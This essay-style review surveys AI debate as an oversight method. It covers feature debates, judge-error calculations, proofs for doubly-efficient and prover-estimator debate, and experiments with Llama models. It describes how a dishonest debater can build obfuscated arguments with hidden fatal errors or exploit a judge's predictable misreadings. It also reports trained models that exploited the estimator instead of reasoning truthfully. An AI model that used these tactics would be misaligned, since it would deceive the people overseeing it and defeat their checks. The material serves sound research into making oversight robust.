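Most of this comparison is inferred from the rules of the games. The point about lies follows from Irving and colleagues' decision to let each model choose which answer to defend, even if both choose the same one. A worker with poor records can't get the job honestly, but a model that loses by lying could have given the true answer. This incentive to tell the truth disappears in experiments that assign one side to lie.

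A protocol in *Refereed Learning* (2025) penalizes lying even more heavily. Two provers, one of them honest, answer a verifier's questions. The first time they disagree, the verifier looks up the right answer, and from then on it uses only the answers of the prover that was right.

For short debates to work, the judge has to decide against a debater if the opponent refutes one of its points, even when she still finds another convincing. Her commitment to this rule matters because, as Irving and colleagues warn, judges may find it unintuitive and need explicit instructions.

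The lesson about the debaters' commitments comes from the debate papers themselves. Kovařík and Carey (2019) showed what can go wrong without these commitments in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* In their *feature debates*, the world is a list of features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Two debaters who know every feature each give an answer, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

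The judge can verify only one feature per debate, but Kovařík and Carey assume that every revealed feature is true, because a debater gains nothing by lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and penalise it. Their judge treats the features as if someone had picked them without regard to their content, even though the debaters chose them.

If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them, so the true answer wins. If it depends on N + 1 features, the debate can fail. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the question is whether an odd number of them are 1. While one relevant feature remains hidden, the judge thinks both answers are equally likely. The debaters' best answer is then 1/2, which is off by 1/2 whether the true answer is 0 or 1.

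Questions about whether every feature is favourable can be unfair to the honest debater. Suppose there are ten relevant features, all of them are 1, and each debater can reveal five. The honest debater reveals five 1s, the other reveals irrelevant features, and the judge puts the chance that all ten are 1 at only 1/32. If the honest debater could instead claim that all ten are 1 and challenge its opponent to name an exception, the judge would need to check only one feature. Debaters can't make binding claims like this in a feature debate. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge this limitation and say that high-level claims and commitments seem critical to debate's success.

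### An opponent and a judge who make mistakes

The next calculations extend the earlier example of a ten-step argument, which is sound half the time and otherwise has one fault in a random place. They are inferences from its assumptions, not experimental results. Suppose the opponent finds the fault with probability q and otherwise challenges a random step. A judge who never misreads a step errs only if the argument is unsound, the opponent fails to find the fault, and the random challenge misses it too:

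error = 1/2 × (1 − q) × 9/10 = 0.45(1 − q).

If the opponent finds the fault 60 per cent of the time, the error probability is 0.18.

Now suppose the judge misreads the challenged step with probability 0.1, whether it is sound or faulty. With q = 0.6, the opponent challenges the faulty step of an unsound argument with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. The judge can then go wrong in three ways:

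- She rejects a sound argument: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
- She misreads the faulty step as sound: 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.032.
- The opponent challenges a sound step of an unsound argument, and she reads it correctly: 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.162.

The total is 0.244. Two thirds of it comes from the opponent's failure to find the fault. Other values of q give:

| Chance that the opponent finds the fault | Error if the judge never misreads | Error if she misreads one step in ten |
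|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

The length of the argument affects the error mainly by changing q. If q stays at 0.6, increasing the number of steps from ten to 100 raises the error only from 0.244 to about 0.26.

The judge's mistakes do more harm if the opponent can predict them. Suppose each sound step has an independent 10 per cent chance of being one she would misread. An opponent who knew her weaknesses could then defeat any sound ten-step argument containing at least one such step, which is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, of them. An opponent who didn't know her weaknesses and challenged a random step would defeat only 10 per cent.

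Training can also make the opponent worse at finding faults. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest and then lose the ability to point out lies because there are none. One model could then start lying again and win for a while.

### Flaws that no one can find

An opponent may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often exploit this by building an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. Their debates were between people, with human judges, on questions that included physics problems.

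Factoring gives a simple example. A computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest model claims that such a number is prime, arguing that it has no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The opponent can show that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, it would have to find out where a factor lies. If the opponent guesses, the dishonest model divides the chosen half again. The method that let a judge settle a count of 10^30 numbers now helps the dishonest model, because a series of guesses will almost certainly miss the factor.

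The judge can't believe an opponent just because he says there is a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help her either, because almost all the steps in the obfuscated argument are correct, as they all are in the sound one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat debate, since a judge might learn to distrust arguments of that form. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and these looked much like honest arguments. To build one, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that this claim supports his answer, then repeats the process. If his answer is wrong, he will probably soon have several false claims to build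 on, without knowing which claims are false.

Honest arguments were also long. Two of them already had around 30 steps with less than half written out. The largest disagreement about an endpoint was between certainty and a probability of 96 per cent, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to decide for the honest side. Barnes and Christiano doubt that judges can be so precise. They give examples of debates without reporting each side's share of wins, so their work shows that the strategy is available but not how often it succeeds.

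They conclude that we may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. This means the argument must be either short enough to search or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

### Writing out every step

One reply is to require a complete argument. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the speaker writes out every step in a form that a person could judge, the opponent names one step, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The honest side wins even against a debater with unlimited computing power.

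The opponent can find a fault because it can go through the whole argument and predict how a person would judge each step. The debaters may also question separate copies of each other that can't communicate, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

People sometimes disagree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the method to uncertain judgements. Suppose a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw. The model must also state how likely a person is to agree, say 3/4. If the opponent challenges that figure, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

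The number of ratings depends on a constant K, not on the length of the argument. K limits how much small changes in people's judgements can affect the final answer. With K = 1, the protocol's constants imply about 20 million ratings for one disputed step. The honest side then wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises this probability. The method saves ratings for long arguments only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

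These guarantees assume that a complete argument exists, that the models can write it, and that they can predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people misjudge some steps. The ten-step example suggests that such errors could be serious if the opponent can predict them.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) seeks similar efficiency with only one prover, which would remove the need for an opponent.

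### Betting on the steps

The other reply keeps the narrowing but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the speaker, or prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The opponent, or estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover's reward grows with the error in the estimator's probabilities, but only if the prover has correctly said in which direction they are wrong.

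Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, and the estimate is then off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from hiding the flaw, although the estimator never finds it.

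Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees for this protocol. If each claim divides into only a few smaller ones, then for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low without much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover can earn a higher reward whatever the estimator does, if the prover knows the answers to all the smaller claims and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

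For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion depends on the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If a correct argument is unstable, the honest prover may lose, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake.

The paper's main theorem originally contained an error in the definition of stability. A July 2026 revision corrects it and adds the three people who found and fixed the error as authors.

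The honest prover's guarantee also weakens as arguments get deeper. Its expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of division. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this lower bound is 1/256. A newer protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has a similar weakness. It catches a wrong answer with probability 1/ρ^d, so the debate has to run many times.

For a chain in which every step must hold, this guarantee is hardly better than checking one step at random. If the prover repeatedly divides a chain of 1,024 steps in half, there are ten levels, and ρ is 2 at each because the conclusion fails if either half does. The newer protocol then guarantees only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a wrong answer in one debate, the same chance that a random check would find a single faulty step. This comparison is an inference from the theorem, but it fits Barnes and Christiano's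 conclusion that debate works best for robust arguments.

### Trials with language models

A theorem about the best way to play has little bearing on an AI system that has not learned to play that way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore lists further conditions for a system trained by debate to be safe. Training must reach an approximate equilibrium, the system must rarely make mistakes at that equilibrium, its error rate must not rise over time in use, and the remaining errors must not be able to cause unacceptable harm.

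Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether training leads to such an equilibrium in prover-estimator debate. They trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. When a debate reached a simple enough claim, larger models checked it several times and took a majority vote. Training lasted up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question in each round. They updated the estimator after every round and the prover after every fifth.

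The debates consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training teaches, and they don't think the models' small size alone explains the failure.

Guan and Hou's trial can't rule out that explanation, however, because it used only small models, which sometimes broke the rules. In a comparison run without training, the estimator occasionally failed to give a valid probability, and the scoring recorded this as a perfect result. They also used repeated checks of the last claim to represent stability, but those checks don't ensure that every division of a claim is stable, as the theorem requires. They included a version closer to the original proposal, in which a challenger picks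 the claim to dispute, but it started from the same small model.

A different experiment, described in *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, let the judge choose what to check. The debaters were two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model. They had page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds and argued for opposing answers to 106 questions, with three debates per question. The judge saw only the arguments. It could ask another model, which had the description, whether particular statements were supported. The dishonest debater won this often:

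| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except those for 20 questions, which come from only 39. With one question, the larger judge's errors rose from 6 to 28. The smaller judge's errors rose from 59 to 68, which could be due to chance.

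A listener who uses an accurate check correctly can't do worse with it than without it, because she can ignore the result. But the checks in these debates were sometimes wrong. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it. The model that answered said no, instead of saying that the text didn't address the point. Errors that made an honest statement look false accounted for about 60 per cent of the cases in which checking changed the larger judge's decision from right to wrong.

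The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted its whole argument. This happened in about 80 per cent of such cases. Listeners in the card game made a similar mistake when they accepted a low card because it matched the speaker's claim. The debaters couldn't tell the judge which statement to look up, so the experiment doesn't test whether an opponent would have chosen better checks.

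Other recent trials don't test the choice of a single step, because the judge sees too little or too much. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), the debaters read a text that the judge never sees, so the judge must rely on their arguments alone. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the debaters support their arguments with reference sources, and the judge may have limited access to evidence. Neither design makes the decision depend on checking one disputed fact.

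The judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reads a complete solution to a math problem and decides whether the final answer is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares full debates with versions in which the judge sees only the first answer, or that answer and a critic's first response. This comparison can show how much an objection helps, but a judge who has the whole answer may notice a fault that the critic missed. Her accuracy therefore doesn't measure how often the critic finds the fault, which is what matters most in the ten-step example.
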